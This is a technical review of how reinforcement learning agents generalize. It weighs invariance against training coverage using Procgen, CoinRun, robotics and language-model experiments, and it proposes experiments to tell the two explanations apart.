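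$$G_\pi = \text{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s) \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid f(s))\big), \qquad G_V = \big(V(s) - V(f(s))\big)^2.$$

Here $s$ is the original image, $f(s)$ is the altered one, and $V$ is the network's prediction of future reward. Training maximizes the PPO objective minus $0.1\,(G_\pi + G_V)$. The network's outputs for the original image serve as fixed targets, so the penalties move its outputs for the altered image towards them.

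Raileanu and colleagues measured a version of the agent called UCB-DrAC, which also chooses among eight alterations before each update. It favours those that have recently led to high returns in training but sometimes tries neglected ones. The choice does not depend on sensitivity to backgrounds. When they compared the alterations on test levels, cropping worked best in about half the games and alterations to colour in only five. The lower divergence may therefore be partly a side effect of training that had little to do with backgrounds.

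They also tested whether the network represented the same moment similarly under two backgrounds, using a measure called cycle-consistency. It takes a frame from one episode and finds the frame with the most similar representation in a second episode, which has the same layout but a different background. It then finds the closest match to that second frame in the first episode. The starting frame counts as consistent if this final match is within one time step of it. A three-way version matches through two other episodes before returning to the first.

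| Agent | Policy divergence | Two-way consistency | Three-way consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.25 | 20.5% | 12.7% |
| RAD | 0.19 | 24.4% | 15.9% |
| UCB-DrAC | 0.16 | 27.7% | 17.3% |

Cycle-consistency complements the divergence because an agent can't score well on it by ignoring the whole screen. The representation has to distinguish different moments while treating the two backgrounds alike. UCB-DrAC gained 7.2 points on that test, but more than 70% of frames still failed the two-way version. Some may have failed because the agent behaved differently in the second episode and never reached a matching position.

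Return improved along with both measures. On average, UCB-DrAC raised training return by 19% and test return by 40% over plain PPO, so better learning on the training levels may explain part of the test gain. It is unlikely to explain the whole gain, because the median change across games was 2% in training and 18.5% on the test. The effect on training also varied greatly by game, with return rising from 6.0 to 11.1 in Plunder but only from 29.1 to 29.5 in Fruitbot.

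Testing the two penalties separately doesn't isolate invariance either. With the best alteration for each game, DrAC raised average test return by 38%. The policy penalty alone raised it by 27% and the value penalty alone by 15%. Only the policy penalty directly trains the agent to choose the same actions on both versions of an image, so its larger gain is some evidence for the invariance explanation. But it also raised training return by 18%, compared with 8% for the value penalty.

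### Can a classifier identify the level?

Garcin and colleagues measured how much Procgen agents trained on 200 levels encode about which level they are in. In these agents, one network feeds both the policy and the prediction of future reward. The researchers trained a linear classifier to identify each observation's level from the output of the last shared layer, without changing the agent. They then tested the classifier on new episodes in the same 200 levels, where random guessing would be right 0.5% of the time.

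The classifier's probabilities also give an estimate of the information in nats:

$$\hat{I} = \ln 200 + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \ln p(i_n \mid h_n),$$

where $h_n$ is the representation of observation $n$ and $i_n$ is the level it came from. The estimate is 5.3 if the classifier is always certain and correct, and zero if it always gives the 200 levels equal probability.

They compared several schemes for choosing which level to play next. Uniform sampling picks every level equally often. Value-loss sampling favours levels where the network predicts future reward badly. Low-information sampling favours levels that are hard for the classifier to identify. The returns below are averages over the 16 games, scaled so that the test return under uniform sampling is 100.

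| Sampling scheme | Classifier accuracy | Information (nats) | Training return | Test return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 49% | 3.31 | 153 | 100 |
| Value-loss | 35% | 2.61 | 170 | 130 |
| Low-information | 19% | 2.00 | 113 | 97 |

Low-information sampling reduced the generalization gap from 53 points to 16, but only because training return fell by 40. Its test return of 97 was the lowest of all the schemes, although that is within the noise of 100. In Dodgeball, classifier accuracy fell from 45% to 6%, but the agents barely learned the game (training return fell from 4.6 to 1.0), and a network that has learned little about a game also has little information about its levels.

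Value-loss sampling did much better, and Garcin, Guo and colleagues (2023) explain why it might reduce memorization in *How the Level Sampling Process Impacts Zero-Shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Future reward depends partly on features specific to each level, such as the distance to the exit. If the agent can't yet see the exit, the network can predict the reward exactly only by recognising the level. A very small prediction error may therefore indicate memorization, and value-loss sampling visits levels with small errors less often. But the error can also be small because the reward is easy to predict from general features. Across games and schemes, the correlation between prediction error and level information was only −0.18.

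Level information had a much stronger correlation with the generalization gap, 0.6 across games and sampling schemes. Some of this probably reflects differences between games, since a game with easily recognised levels may also be hard to generalize in. Within individual games, the link to test return is weaker. In Bigfish, value-loss sampling cut classifier accuracy from 67% to 17% and raised test return from 4.2 to 11.5, as expected. But the same scheme increased level information in Dodgeball, Heist, Jumper, Leaper and Maze, and average test return still rose in all five, though the rises in Heist and Maze were too small to be reliable.

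The contrast between Bigfish and Maze helps explain these results. Many Bigfish levels look alike, but some have a distinctive background. Garcin and colleagues suggest that an agent can use the background to recognise the level and anticipate where fish will appear, a strategy that fails in a new level. In Maze, the agent sees the whole layout and needs to know where the walls are, but the layout is different in every level, so the walls are enough to identify it. Classifier accuracy in Maze stayed above 60% under every sampling scheme.

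Level-identity information is therefore a poor substitute for sensitivity to a nuisance factor. The toy game has 200 training levels, ten in each of 20 themes. If the lookup agent's representation contains just the theme, a classifier can identify the level from it only 10% of the time. For a perfect maze solver that ignores colour, the classifier could be right close to 100% of the time, because the representation contains the walls. By this measure, the agent with no invariance would look much less specialized to its training levels than the invariant one.

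The classifier's accuracy can also mislead, because a linear classifier may miss information that a more complex one would find, and the policy may ignore information that is present in the representation. The mutual-information bound concerns a different quantity and doesn't resolve these problems, so the measure's usefulness depends on how well it predicts behaviour.

### Small gaps with poor returns

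Garcin and colleagues examined Miner more closely because value-loss sampling had not clearly helped there. With 200 levels, value-loss sampling reduced the generalization gap from 3.3 to 1.7, but 1.3 of that 1.6-point reduction came from a lower training return. Test return rose from 9.3 to 9.6, which was not statistically significant.

Garcin and colleagues then varied the number of training levels. Under uniform sampling, more levels raised test return and narrowed the gap between training and test return, as in earlier experiments. Under value-loss sampling, the gap narrowed because agents did worse on the training levels, and test return didn't improve. These agents had learned the levels they practised most. Their return was similar to that of the uniformly trained agents when Garcin and colleagues weighted each level by how often the scheme chose it, but dropped when they weighted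 all training levels equally. This drop, which they call the shift gap, was about as large as the training return lost under value-loss sampling. Adding levels didn't help these agents much because they were practising an increasingly unrepresentative selection.

DRED, their method for generating new levels, is meant to avoid that problem. They tested it in a grid world where the agent sees only nearby tiles and has to find a hidden goal. Moss is more common near the goal and lava far from it, so a good agent searches where there is moss. They trained a generative model on 512 levels and used it to produce new ones by blending pairs of them. The agent trained on both original and generated levels, with the share of generated levels growing over time.

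| Training levels | Return on the 512 originals | Test return |
|---|---|---|
| Originals, uniform sampling | 0.93 | 0.67 |
| Originals, value-loss sampling | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| Originals and DRED's levels | 0.92 | 0.82 |
| Levels with random tile positions | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Levels from repeated random edits (ACCEL) | 0.27 | 0.29 |

DRED raised test return by 0.15 while return on the original levels stayed almost the same, so better learning on those levels can't explain the gain. The method adds coverage by design, and the levels it adds matched the placement of moss and lava in the originals much more closely than randomly built levels did. This variety may also have pushed the agent towards a general rule about moss. On levels with unfamiliar layout patterns and moss two to five times sparser than in training, DRED's agents scored 0.74, while agents that sampled the original levels uniformly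 scored 0.32.

The last two rows of the table have almost no generalization gap. ACCEL's agents did well on the levels that ACCEL generated, but those levels had lost the original levels' relationship between moss, lava and the goal. The agents had learned a different task and were about equally bad at the original levels and the test levels.

### Separating the policy from the reward prediction

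If predicting reward encourages a network to recognise levels, the actor, which chooses actions, should represent less level information when the critic, which predicts reward, is a separate network. Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025) tested this on Procgen in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*. They estimated the information from distances between neighbouring representations instead of training a classifier.

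With PPO, the separate actor had 20% less information about individual levels than the shared network, and the separate critic had 35% more. Separating the networks improved both training and test return. The separated agent also beat a shared network with four times as many parameters, so extra capacity doesn't explain the improvement. The result fits the idea that a policy generalizes better when it carries less level information, but separation also changed other information in the actor's representation. It contained 23% more information about which action the agent had taken between two frames, and 96% less about whether two frames were consecutive.

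The same researchers prove that even the best actor may have to keep some information about the level. In their example, an agent inspects parts on an assembly line and must reject defective ones. The smallest representation that lets it do this perfectly has only two values, "accept" and "reject". If 10% of parts are defective in one level and 30% in another, seeing "reject" makes the second level more likely. If the two levels are equally common, the representation carries about 0.03 nats of information about the level, and the agent would make mistakes if that information were removed.

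Their results for augmentation don't fit easily with a simple account based on level information. They applied DrAC's penalties to the actor in PPO, Phasic Policy Gradient (PPG) and a variant of PPG. Training and test return improved with all three, but the measured information about levels barely changed. This suggests that augmentation can improve generalization without making levels much harder to identify. The result is consistent with the lower background divergence that Raileanu and colleagues found, because a network could stop responding to backgrounds and still recognise levels from their layouts.

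Phasic Policy Gradient periodically trains the actor's network to predict reward as well, using large batches of past experience. These additional updates made the actor encode more information about levels, yet the algorithm outperformed PPO. When Garcin and colleagues varied the batch size, performance improved only with large, diverse batches. They conclude that the amount of reward information the actor encodes matters less than whether that information applies across levels.

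Measurements inside an agent can also change because the agent collects different data. After separation, PPO's actor had 37% more information about future reward, although it wasn't trained to predict reward. It had more because the observations contained more information about reward, and the actor retained about the same share of it as before. The critic had evidently influenced which states the agent visited. Level information in the observations changed little in these experiments, but anyone comparing two agents' representations should still test both on the same observations.

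### Features that people can interpret

Researchers can also study invariance by examining what a network's internal features respond to. In one set of CoinRun experiments, researchers trained 14 agents, two for each of seven numbers of training levels. They compressed the activity of the third convolutional layer into eight features and used attribution, which estimates how much each part of an image raised or lowered the predicted reward. Two researchers then rated the features. A good feature consistently picked out the same kind of object, such as a coin or a buzzsaw, and affected the predicted reward in a sensible way. For instance, a background object should have no effect.

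The table averages the results over both agents and, for the ratings, over both researchers.

| Training levels | Unseen levels solved | Features rated interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.0% | 20% |
| 300 | 67.3% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 74.2% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 90.1% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 97.5% | 68% |
| 30,000 | 98.8% | 85% |
| 100,000 | 99.3% | 84% |

Agents trained on 100 levels solved almost all of them, but their features often responded to irrelevant background objects. Their predicted reward also rose smoothly through each level, which suggests that they had memorized how many steps remained. In agents trained on 100,000 levels, most features matched objects that mattered in the game. Under the researchers' diversity hypothesis, interpretable features tend to appear at a given level of abstraction if and only if the training data is diverse enough at that level.

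The two columns of results don't always rise together. Between 100 and 1,000 levels, success on unseen levels increased by 11 points while the interpretability ratings, if anything, got worse. Greater coverage might explain this early gain, but the ratings are too noisy to show that the features stayed the same. For one agent trained on 100 levels, one researcher rated 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other rated 8.75%.

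The researchers called the results primarily illustrative and the hypothesis highly unproven. They hid the number of training levels from the raters, but the raters could have inferred it from the smoothness of the predicted reward. The researchers also stopped rating once they thought the trend was clear, which may have exaggerated it.

They had stronger evidence about what individual features do. They edited a well-trained agent's weights to suppress the feature that responded to buzzsaws. Deaths from buzzsaws rose from 0.37% of levels to 12.76%, while deaths from enemies stayed about the same. Unlike the ratings, this is a causal test, and it confirms that the agent used the feature to avoid buzzsaws. When they instead made the buzzsaws invisible, the unedited agent died from them in 32% of levels, so the edited agent must still have had other ways of detecting them.

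The same agent failed about one level in 200, but it was still not fully invariant to backgrounds. It once mistook a curved yellow-brown shape in the background for a coin, and its estimated chance of success rose from 95% to 98% for a single step. The error didn't affect its actions, so a test of action probabilities might have missed it.

The study also found that one network may combine invariance with memorisation. CoinRun arranges objects differently in every level but draws them from a small set of images. Features in the middle of the network recognised objects in new arrangements, while earlier layers seemed to rely mostly on memorised combinations of colours. If so, the agent had learned to generalise across layouts, which varied widely in training, but had memorised patterns in the less varied artwork.

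### Measures from image classification

Researchers who study image classifiers have developed more precise measures, usually for equivariance. Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, measured how fast a network's output changes as a transformation begins. Let $T_t(x)$ be the image $x$ rotated by an angle $t$. A classifier's answer shouldn't change under a small rotation, so its error is

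$$\mathcal{L}f(x) = \frac{d}{dt}\, f(T_t(x))\Big|_{t=0}.$$

For a layer whose output should rotate with the image, they rotate the output back before taking the derivative. Squaring the result and averaging over outputs and images gives a single score, which is zero if small rotations have no unwanted effect. The same method works for shifts and shears, and could work for a gradual change of tint in a game. It can't measure the effect of replacing a forest with a desert, because that change can't be made in infinitesimal steps.

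They applied the measure to 410 image classifiers and found that more accurate ones tended to have lower equivariance error, whatever their architecture. Enlarging the network or the training set often reduced the error more than an architectural change designed to reduce it. Training recipes that blend pairs of images, much as mixreg does, were also associated with lower error, although blending has no obvious connection to shifts or rotations.

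We would expect these correlations even if equivariance were only a consequence of accuracy, because an accurate learner is nearly invariant over the range of the test. A positive correlation between invariance and test return is therefore weak evidence that invariance caused the return, unless invariance is measured beyond that range. Raileanu and colleagues probably did measure beyond it in part, since their background swaps used artwork from other games.

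The choice of measure matters too. Bruintjes, Motyka and van Gemert (2023), in *What Affects Learned Equivariance in Deep Image Recognition Models?*, correlated each feature's response to an image with its response to a shifted copy. In contrast to Gruver and colleagues, they found that smaller networks learned more equivariance, but this was in intermediate layers, and the difference had mostly disappeared by the end of the network. Equivariance to shifts also correlated positively with accuracy, though across only six networks. Random crops increased equivariance in the middle and later layers, while pasting part of one image into another slightly reduced it in the middle layers.

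Neither approach fully separates a layer that has discarded an image's position from one that has recorded it differently. *SEIS* (Lin, Farrahi and Cai, 2026) addresses this with two scores. The method passes an image and a transformed copy through a layer, keeps the main patterns of spatial activity in each, and finds the pairs of patterns, one from each version, that correlate best. The equivariance score is the average correlation, which is high if the information survives in any linearly recoverable form. The invariance score also requires the paired patterns to occupy the same positions. When Lin and colleagues shifted or rotated a layer's output directly, the equivariance score stayed above 0.85 while the invariance score fell sharply, as it should.

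Lin and colleagues found that augmentation with small rotations, shifts and changes of size raised the invariance score of the deepest layer from about 0.28 to 0.41 in a standard classifier trained on small photographs. The equivariance score also rose, from about 0.45 to 0.62, so the network became more invariant without discarding more spatial information. The invariance score was still far below 1, even though they tested the network with the same kinds of changes it had seen in training.

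Learned equivariance also weakens outside the training data. Gruver and colleagues found that classifiers were less equivariant on test images than on training images, and even less so on medical images of tissue and retinas. Convolutional networks and transformers showed similar declines. The transformations were the same throughout, so a network can respond correctly to a small shift in a familiar image but not in an unfamiliar one.

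The result is a reason for caution about the background swaps in Procgen, which used observations from training levels. An agent may act the same way against a new background when it knows the layout well, but lose some of that invariance in a layout it has never seen. Low divergence on training levels therefore does not establish that invariance raises return on new levels. An experimenter could check by making the same swaps on unseen levels and comparing the two divergences.

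## Tests on factors that training did not vary

In the toy game, testing on a 21st theme distinguishes the lookup agent from the theme-blind one because training never covered that theme. But in real tests, a new background may resemble an old one, or an augmentation may already have produced something close to it, so success doesn't prove invariance. Failure doesn't prove memorization either, because a network may have learned to ignore colour changes within a wide range and fail only outside it. The most informative experiments therefore vary one factor at a time, or test at several distances from the training data.

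### Unseen themes in CoinRun

CoinRun has 34 backgrounds, six kinds of ground, five characters and nine kinds of moving obstacle. *Network Randomization* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2019) trained agents on 500 levels that used half of these themes, then tested them on 1,000 different levels that used the other half.

Their method is the random convolution that RAD later borrowed. The program draws new filter weights at every training iteration, so a level's colours and textures keep changing while its layout stays the same. About a tenth of the time, it leaves the images unaltered. The training loss also includes a small penalty,

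$$\beta\,\big\| h(f(s)) - h(s) \big\|^2,$$

where $s$ is the original image, $f(s)$ is the filtered one, $h$ is the output of the network's last hidden layer, and $\beta = 0.002$. The penalty pushes the network to represent both versions alike.

On unseen themes, agents trained with random convolution solved 58.7% of levels, compared with 39.8% for agents trained with coloured-rectangle cutout. The random-convolution agents solved 99.6% of their training levels, a gap of about 41 points. Part of that gap comes from the new layouts, because Cobbe and colleagues' IMPALA-CNN solved only 80% of unseen levels after training on 500, even with the same pool of themes in training and testing. If an agent unaffected by theme would also reach about 80%, random convolution removed nearly half of the cutout agents' shortfall from that level. This estimate is rough because the two studies trained their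 agents differently.

In a smaller experiment, Lee and colleagues removed the effect of layout by training agents on a single level with a single background for 100 million steps, then replacing only the background. The table gives the percentage of successful attempts and the two-way cycle-consistency of the network's representation across backgrounds.

| Training method | Original background | New backgrounds | Cycle-consistency |
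|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 100 | 34.6 | 18.9 |
| Dropout | 100 | 25.3 | 13.3 |
| Weight penalty | 98.3 | 34.1 | 24.4 |
| Cutout with coloured rectangles | 100 | 41.9 | 27.8 |
| Colour jitter | 100 | 43.1 | 32.2 |
| Random convolution | 95.0 | 76.7 | 64.7 |
| Random convolution with the penalty on $h$ | 100 | 78.1 | 67.8 |

Plain PPO and the full method both solved the original level every time, so better performance in training can't explain the difference of 43.5 points on new backgrounds. The weight penalty didn't help here, although it narrows the ordinary generalization gap in CoinRun. A method can evidently reduce overfitting to levels without making the agent less sensitive to backgrounds.

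The consistency scores are also more convincing than those from the Procgen background swaps because people played the episodes, so differences in the agents' behaviour couldn't affect which moments the researchers compared. Random convolution raised consistency to 64.7% even without the penalty that directly trains the network to match representations.

Laskin and colleagues repeated the 500-level test with their own augmentations. Random convolution, colour jitter and cutout-colour all helped more on unseen themes than cropping did. In ordinary Bigfish, where training and test levels share a pool of artwork, cropping was the best of their augmentations and random convolution was among the worst. The most useful augmentation depends on how the test differs from training. The repeat is not fully independent, because Kimin Lee was a lead author of both papers.

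### Did the new colours cover the test?

The success of colour-changing augmentation could still be due to coverage. The training levels had beige and blue characters, and the test levels had green, pink and yellow ones. Random filters may well have produced similar colours during training. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, colour jitter changed only brightness, contrast and saturation, and it helped much less than random convolution, which changes colours more widely. We would expect this if the benefit depended on how much of the test's colour range the augmentation covered.

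The results on new backgrounds are harder to explain this way. Twelve of the 17 test backgrounds came from two collections of space scenes, but none of the 17 training backgrounds did. A filter three pixels wide can change a background's colours, but it can't add large shapes such as nebulae. The agents therefore coped, at least some of the time, with shapes that appeared in neither the training levels nor the augmented images. They may have learned to ignore backgrounds in general, or only to respond less to fine texture and colour.

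A network can also learn an invariance through coverage. Lee and colleagues trained image classifiers on bright dogs and dark cats, then tested them on dark dogs and bright cats. The plain classifier was right 40.3% of the time, and the one trained with random convolution 84.4%. A random filter can darken a bright dog, so the augmentation probably supplied missing combinations of animal and brightness. Training would then have discouraged the classifier from using brightness to tell the animals apart.

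Comparisons with training on more real environments have the same ambiguity. In DeepMind Lab, a 3D maze game, plain PPO agents scored 55 on unseen wall and floor styles after training on one combination of styles, and 218 after training on 16. Agents with random convolution scored 358 after training on one. Lee and colleagues conclude that their method works better than adding environments. But the 16 combinations contained only four wall styles and four floor styles, while the random filters produced new colours throughout training, so the agents with random convolution may have seen a wider range of colours.

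Random convolution also assumes that exact colours don't matter. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that it would fail if colour were the only way to tell which objects to collect and which to avoid. When they had agents collect gold coins and avoid silver ones, the agents still did well, which the researchers attribute to other clues, such as location. An agent can therefore earn its training reward without using the feature that defines its task.

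### When the coin moves

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained CoinRun agents on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps. Layouts, backgrounds and enemies varied, but the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. They tested the agents with the coin at a random accessible location. The agents still avoided obstacles and enemies, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

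Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that the agent keeps its skills but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. The paper *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a similar agent, also trained on 100,000 levels, collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The small difference may reflect only the first agent's greater skill at avoiding hazards. An agent running right will hit many coins by accident, so it is hard to tell from a success rate near 60% whether the agent is looking for them.

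In these experiments, the agents failed because they were invariant to something that matters. A policy that always runs right ignores the coin's position, just as other policies ignore the background theme. Running right and seeking the coin earned the same reward in all 100,000 training levels, so the agents had no reason to learn to seek the coin. Langosco and colleagues calculated how often an agent that couldn't see the coin would miss it. Their agents missed it less often than that, so the invariance was not quite complete.

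The part of the network that predicts reward had also learned the wrong cue. Across 950 images, it predicted much more reward at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. The predicted reward was highest just before the end wall, but when the researchers made that wall permeable, the agents ran through it all 114 times they reached it. The policy had learned to go right rather than to stay where the predicted reward was highest. The coin-detecting features that Hilton and colleagues found in CoinRun agents therefore don't establish that those agents would go to the coin if it were moved.

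Another experiment by the team separated colour from shape. Agents learned to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. They chose the gem 89% of the time. Either feature was enough to identify the goal during training, and the agents had come to rely mainly on colour.

### How much variation was enough?

Placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly improved the agents' pursuit of it, and further randomization helped more. At 2%, the agents had little incentive to pursue the coin. If an agent that runs right collects about 55% of randomly placed coins, ignoring the coin's position lowers its training success by only about 0.9 percentage points.

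Two percent of 100,000 levels is still 2,000 levels, and IMPALA-CNN agents trained on 2,000 ordinary CoinRun levels solved 91% of unseen ones. But 2% of the training time is only about 4 million steps. The result is consistent with an agent that needed little evidence to learn the general rule, or with one that saw a good sample of coin positions.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) offers better evidence of a general rule. It repeated the CoinRun test and trained some agents with coins placed anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level. Those agents then collected coins placed anywhere in the level. Most of the test positions were outside the training range, so having seen the positions in training can't fully explain their success. The agents may instead have learned what a nearby coin looks like on screen, which would transfer to new positions because CoinRun's view follows the character.

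A little variation in training, which was enough in the other game, was not enough in the maze experiments. Langosco and colleagues first trained agents with cheese always in the upper right corner, and the agents kept going there when the cheese moved. The researchers then placed the cheese at random within a region around that corner, varying the region's size from 1 to 16. As the region grew, the agents performed better when the cheese could be anywhere in the maze, but they still used location as a clue until the region was quite large.

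### Diversity across successive tasks

The coin experiments changed one factor in an existing game. *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning* (Seth, Shah and colleagues, 2026) introduces Banyan, a game built so that three factors can be varied separately. An agent in a grid world combines and transforms objects to make a goal object. Tasks differ in the layout of the grid, the structure of the recipe for the goal object, and the particular objects in that recipe. The agent sees the grid and a description of the goal object, but not the recipe. The rules for combining objects never change.

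In the first experiment, agents trained on a set of tasks that varied in one factor, then switched to new values of that factor. The second set held 10,000 new layouts, 10,000 new choices of objects, or 256 new recipe structures. Seth and colleagues measured the transfer gap,

$$\Delta_2 = S_{\text{start}}(d_2) - S_{\text{end}}(d_1),$$

where $S_{\text{end}}(d_1)$ is the success rate at the end of training on the first set and $S_{\text{start}}(d_2)$ is the rate at the start of the second. This is close to the ordinary generalization gap with its sign reversed.

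Increasing the variety of any of the three factors brought the transfer gap close to zero. This held for PPO and for PQN, an algorithm that chooses actions by predicting their value. In a game with continuous movement, the gap shrank only from about −0.95 with one choice of objects to about −0.5 with 1,000. These tests show that variety in a factor helps with new values of that factor, but not whether an agent trained on many layouts would do better with new recipes.

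Seth and colleagues then trained agents on ten sets of tasks in turn, varying layouts and recipe structures together. With 16 layouts and 16 structures in each set, success at the end of a set rose from about 0.69 on the first to 0.94 on the tenth. With 256 of each, it had reached 0.79 by the third set but only 0.81 by the tenth. Greater variety limited how much agents improved on each new set. It did not harm transfer, because agents still began each set at about the level they had reached on the previous one.

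Larger networks, a transformer and three continual-learning methods did not remove this plateau. A similar pattern appeared in Kinetix, a physics game with randomly generated tasks. So limited capacity and features specific to Banyan probably don't fully explain the plateau, although most of these comparisons used only three runs per setting.

With 256 layouts and 256 structures, performance on the first set rose from about 0.77 when the agents finished training on it to 0.93 after they had trained on the other nine. The agents never returned to the first set, so they must have learned something from later tasks that also applied to earlier ones. They could have learned a general rule about recipes, or improved at steps that many recipes share through extra practice.

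If the sets are equally hard, an agent that relied only on such shared knowledge should do about as well on the tenth set as on the first. These agents scored 0.12 lower on the tenth, even though they had just trained on it, so they had probably also kept something specific to the first set. Seth and colleagues suggest that the features an agent learns early may bias what it learns later, which would explain why agents improved at old tasks while making little progress on new ones.

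### Robots and unfamiliar objects

In robotics, researchers can vary scenery, which is mostly a nuisance factor, separately from objects, which change how the robot should act. Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues (2026) did this in *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement*, using a simulator where a robot picks up household objects. They started with an existing policy, $\pi_{0.5}$, which turns camera images and written instructions into movements and succeeded in about 30% of the training tasks. They trained it further with reinforcement learning on 1 to 144 tasks.

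They compared three methods:

- Filtered fine-tuning trains the policy to copy its own successful attempts.
- Best-of-N leaves the policy unchanged. It trains a critic to predict the reward of each action, then picks the highest-scoring of 32 actions that the policy proposes.
- OGPO trains a critic and updates the policy towards actions that the critic scores highly.

Training on a single task made the robot worse at picking up objects not included in that training. With more tasks, the methods that used a critic began to generalize, and their success rates exceeded the original policy's by up to 58 percentage points in new scenes with familiar objects and up to 39 points with new objects. Filtered fine-tuning improved much less.

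Korniak and colleagues separated the two kinds of variety by training OGPO either on more scenes with one object or on more objects with one scene each. Adding scenes helped most in new scenes, and adding objects helped most with new objects. Even after training on 16 scenes with one object, the robot hardly beat the original policy on new objects. Adding objects also raised success in new scenes, but each object may have come with a different scene, which would have added some variety in scenery too.

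When the researchers trained the robot on a single object and tested it with a knife, both methods that used a critic did better after training on a spatula than on a box. Both cases had the same number of tasks, so the spatula's similarity in shape to the knife is a better explanation for the difference than quantity.

The larger experiments followed the same pattern. OGPO improved on forks and knives when the training set, which always included spatulas, grew from one task to four. With Best-of-N, success on wine bottles rose from 0.24 to 0.44, mainly when the set reached 144 tasks and gained bottle-like objects such as soap dispensers. But each larger set added other objects too, so these results don't isolate the effect of resemblance as well as the knife test does.

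Updating the policy helped mainly with objects that resembled those in training, and could worsen performance on others. Filtered fine-tuning and OGPO both did much worse than the original policy on wine bottles. OGPO reached only 0.12 there with 144 tasks, while Best-of-N, which did not change the policy, reached 0.44. The critic had evidently learned something useful about wine bottles that the policy updates did not preserve.

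The results also depended on which parts of the policy the researchers updated. With filtered fine-tuning on 64 tasks, updating the whole network gave success rates more than 12 points higher on training tasks and in new scenes than updating only the part that produces movements. But on new objects, updating the whole network lowered success by 10.6 points relative to the original policy, while the smaller update lowered it by 2.2 points. Both updates used the same training tasks, so task coverage alone can't explain the difference.

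A correct grip depends on the object, so the gains on new objects can't come from ignoring the object. They could come from learning a general rule for choosing a grip or from reusing grips that worked on similar shapes, and the results mostly support the second explanation. The policy had already learned from a lot of robot data before these experiments, so the objects were new only to the reinforcement learning stage.

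### Language models on new kinds of problem

Researchers can run a similar test on language models by holding out whole families of problems from training. In *RLVE*, models improved on held-out environments as training variety grew, but *RLVE* chose those environments at random from the same suite of 400 as the training environments. Many environments in that suite come from programming competitions, so a held-out environment may closely resemble one used in training.

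*A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) compared training on 20,000 problems from one environment with training on the same number from four environments with different kinds of programming exercise. Using four environments improved results on mathematics tests outside the training domain, so the gain doesn't require more data in total.

*Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* (2026) trained a language model to interact with environments whose rules it had to discover, then tested it on 11 families of environments. Average gains were 0.56 on held-out versions of the training families and 0.63 on new families of optimization problems similar to those in training. Gains fell to 0.24 and 0.16 in two groups less like the training families, which changed the structure of the decisions or restricted how the model could probe the environment. Some of what the model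 learned worked beyond its training families, but much of the benefit depended on similarity to them. Differences in difficulty or in the model's starting scores could account for some of the decline.

### Why generalization follows the varied factors

In most of these experiments, agents generalized best along the factors that training had varied. Coverage would produce this pattern, and the knife result and the decline across language-model families fit it well. Coverage is a weaker explanation for the results with coins that moved far outside the rightmost 20% of a level, and with levels in Garcin and colleagues' moss-and-lava game that had much less moss than any training level.

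The invariance explanation predicts the same pattern for a different reason. An agent learns to ignore the background only if relying on it loses reward, which can't happen when the background never changes. Likewise, if the coin is always in the same place, the agent has no reason to use the coin's position. Once a factor varies enough that following the wrong rule loses reward, generalization should extend beyond the training values. That happened in CoinRun, but in the maze, agents still relied partly on location even when the cheese could appear anywhere in a fairly large region during training.

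Adding variety to training usually changes both the range of situations the agent sees and its incentives. A randomly placed coin shows the agent a new position and also increases the reward it loses by running past the coin. Recolouring a level shows the agent a new appearance and also makes any rule based on the old colours less reliable. To separate the two effects, an experimenter would have to change how much reward the agent loses by relying on a factor while keeping that factor's range of training values the same.

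## Experiments that could separate the two explanations

An experiment could change how often an agent fails by relying on a level's theme by varying how often each theme appears with each exit direction. Suppose ten themes are paired with an exit on the right and ten with an exit on the left, and the pairing holds in 95% of levels in one training set and 50% in another. Both sets show every theme with exits on both sides, but an agent that picks its direction by theme fails 5% of its training levels in the first set and 50% in the second.

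If agents learn to ignore themes by losing reward, those trained on the evenly mixed set should do better with a 21st theme. If they instead learn each theme they see, both groups should do equally badly with it. The six designs below use similar comparisons, and most need a game with separate controls for each factor.

### Games with separate controls

Kirk and colleagues distinguish generators that take only a seed, such as Procgen's, from controllable environments, where the experimenter sets each factor directly. *C-Procgen* (Tan, Wang and Wang, 2023) exposes more than 200 settings across the 16 Procgen games, such as map size, character speed and how much of the level the character can see. A program can read these settings and change them between episodes, and each game step takes only about 10% longer.

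The main kinds of setting Tan and colleagues list don't include background artwork, so an experimenter would probably have to add a control for it. Ko and Ok added one to Procgen, which let them test agents separately on the training levels with new backgrounds and on new levels.

Banyan, the object-combining game from Seth and colleagues, has separate controls for layouts, objects and recipes, but all three affect what the agent should do, so none is a nuisance factor. Adding a colour theme with no effect on the rules would make Banyan suitable for testing invariance.

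### Crossing level count, augmentation and network size

The broadest design trains agents on every combination of several numbers of training levels (one of them unlimited), two network sizes, and augmentation on or off. The algorithm, number of training steps and test levels stay the same.

Under both explanations, augmentation should help less as training levels are added, so that decline can't be used to distinguish them. Training on unlimited levels is useful because it reveals gains that don't come from reducing overfitting to a fixed set of levels. If a method also helps there, part of its benefit probably comes from faster learning, whether or not invariance causes the speedup.

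Reporting training and test return for every combination is more reliable than estimating the generalization gain by subtracting the gain with unlimited levels from the gain at a smaller level count. In CoinRun, the subtraction works at 4,000 levels, where it attributes 9.2 points of IMPALA-CNN's lead over Nature-CNN to generalization, close to the 10.0 points that come from its smaller generalization gap. At 500 levels it attributes only 1.4 points to generalization, although the gaps differ by 8.4. It fails there because both networks could fit 500 levels, so IMPALA-CNN had almost no training advantage to subtract.

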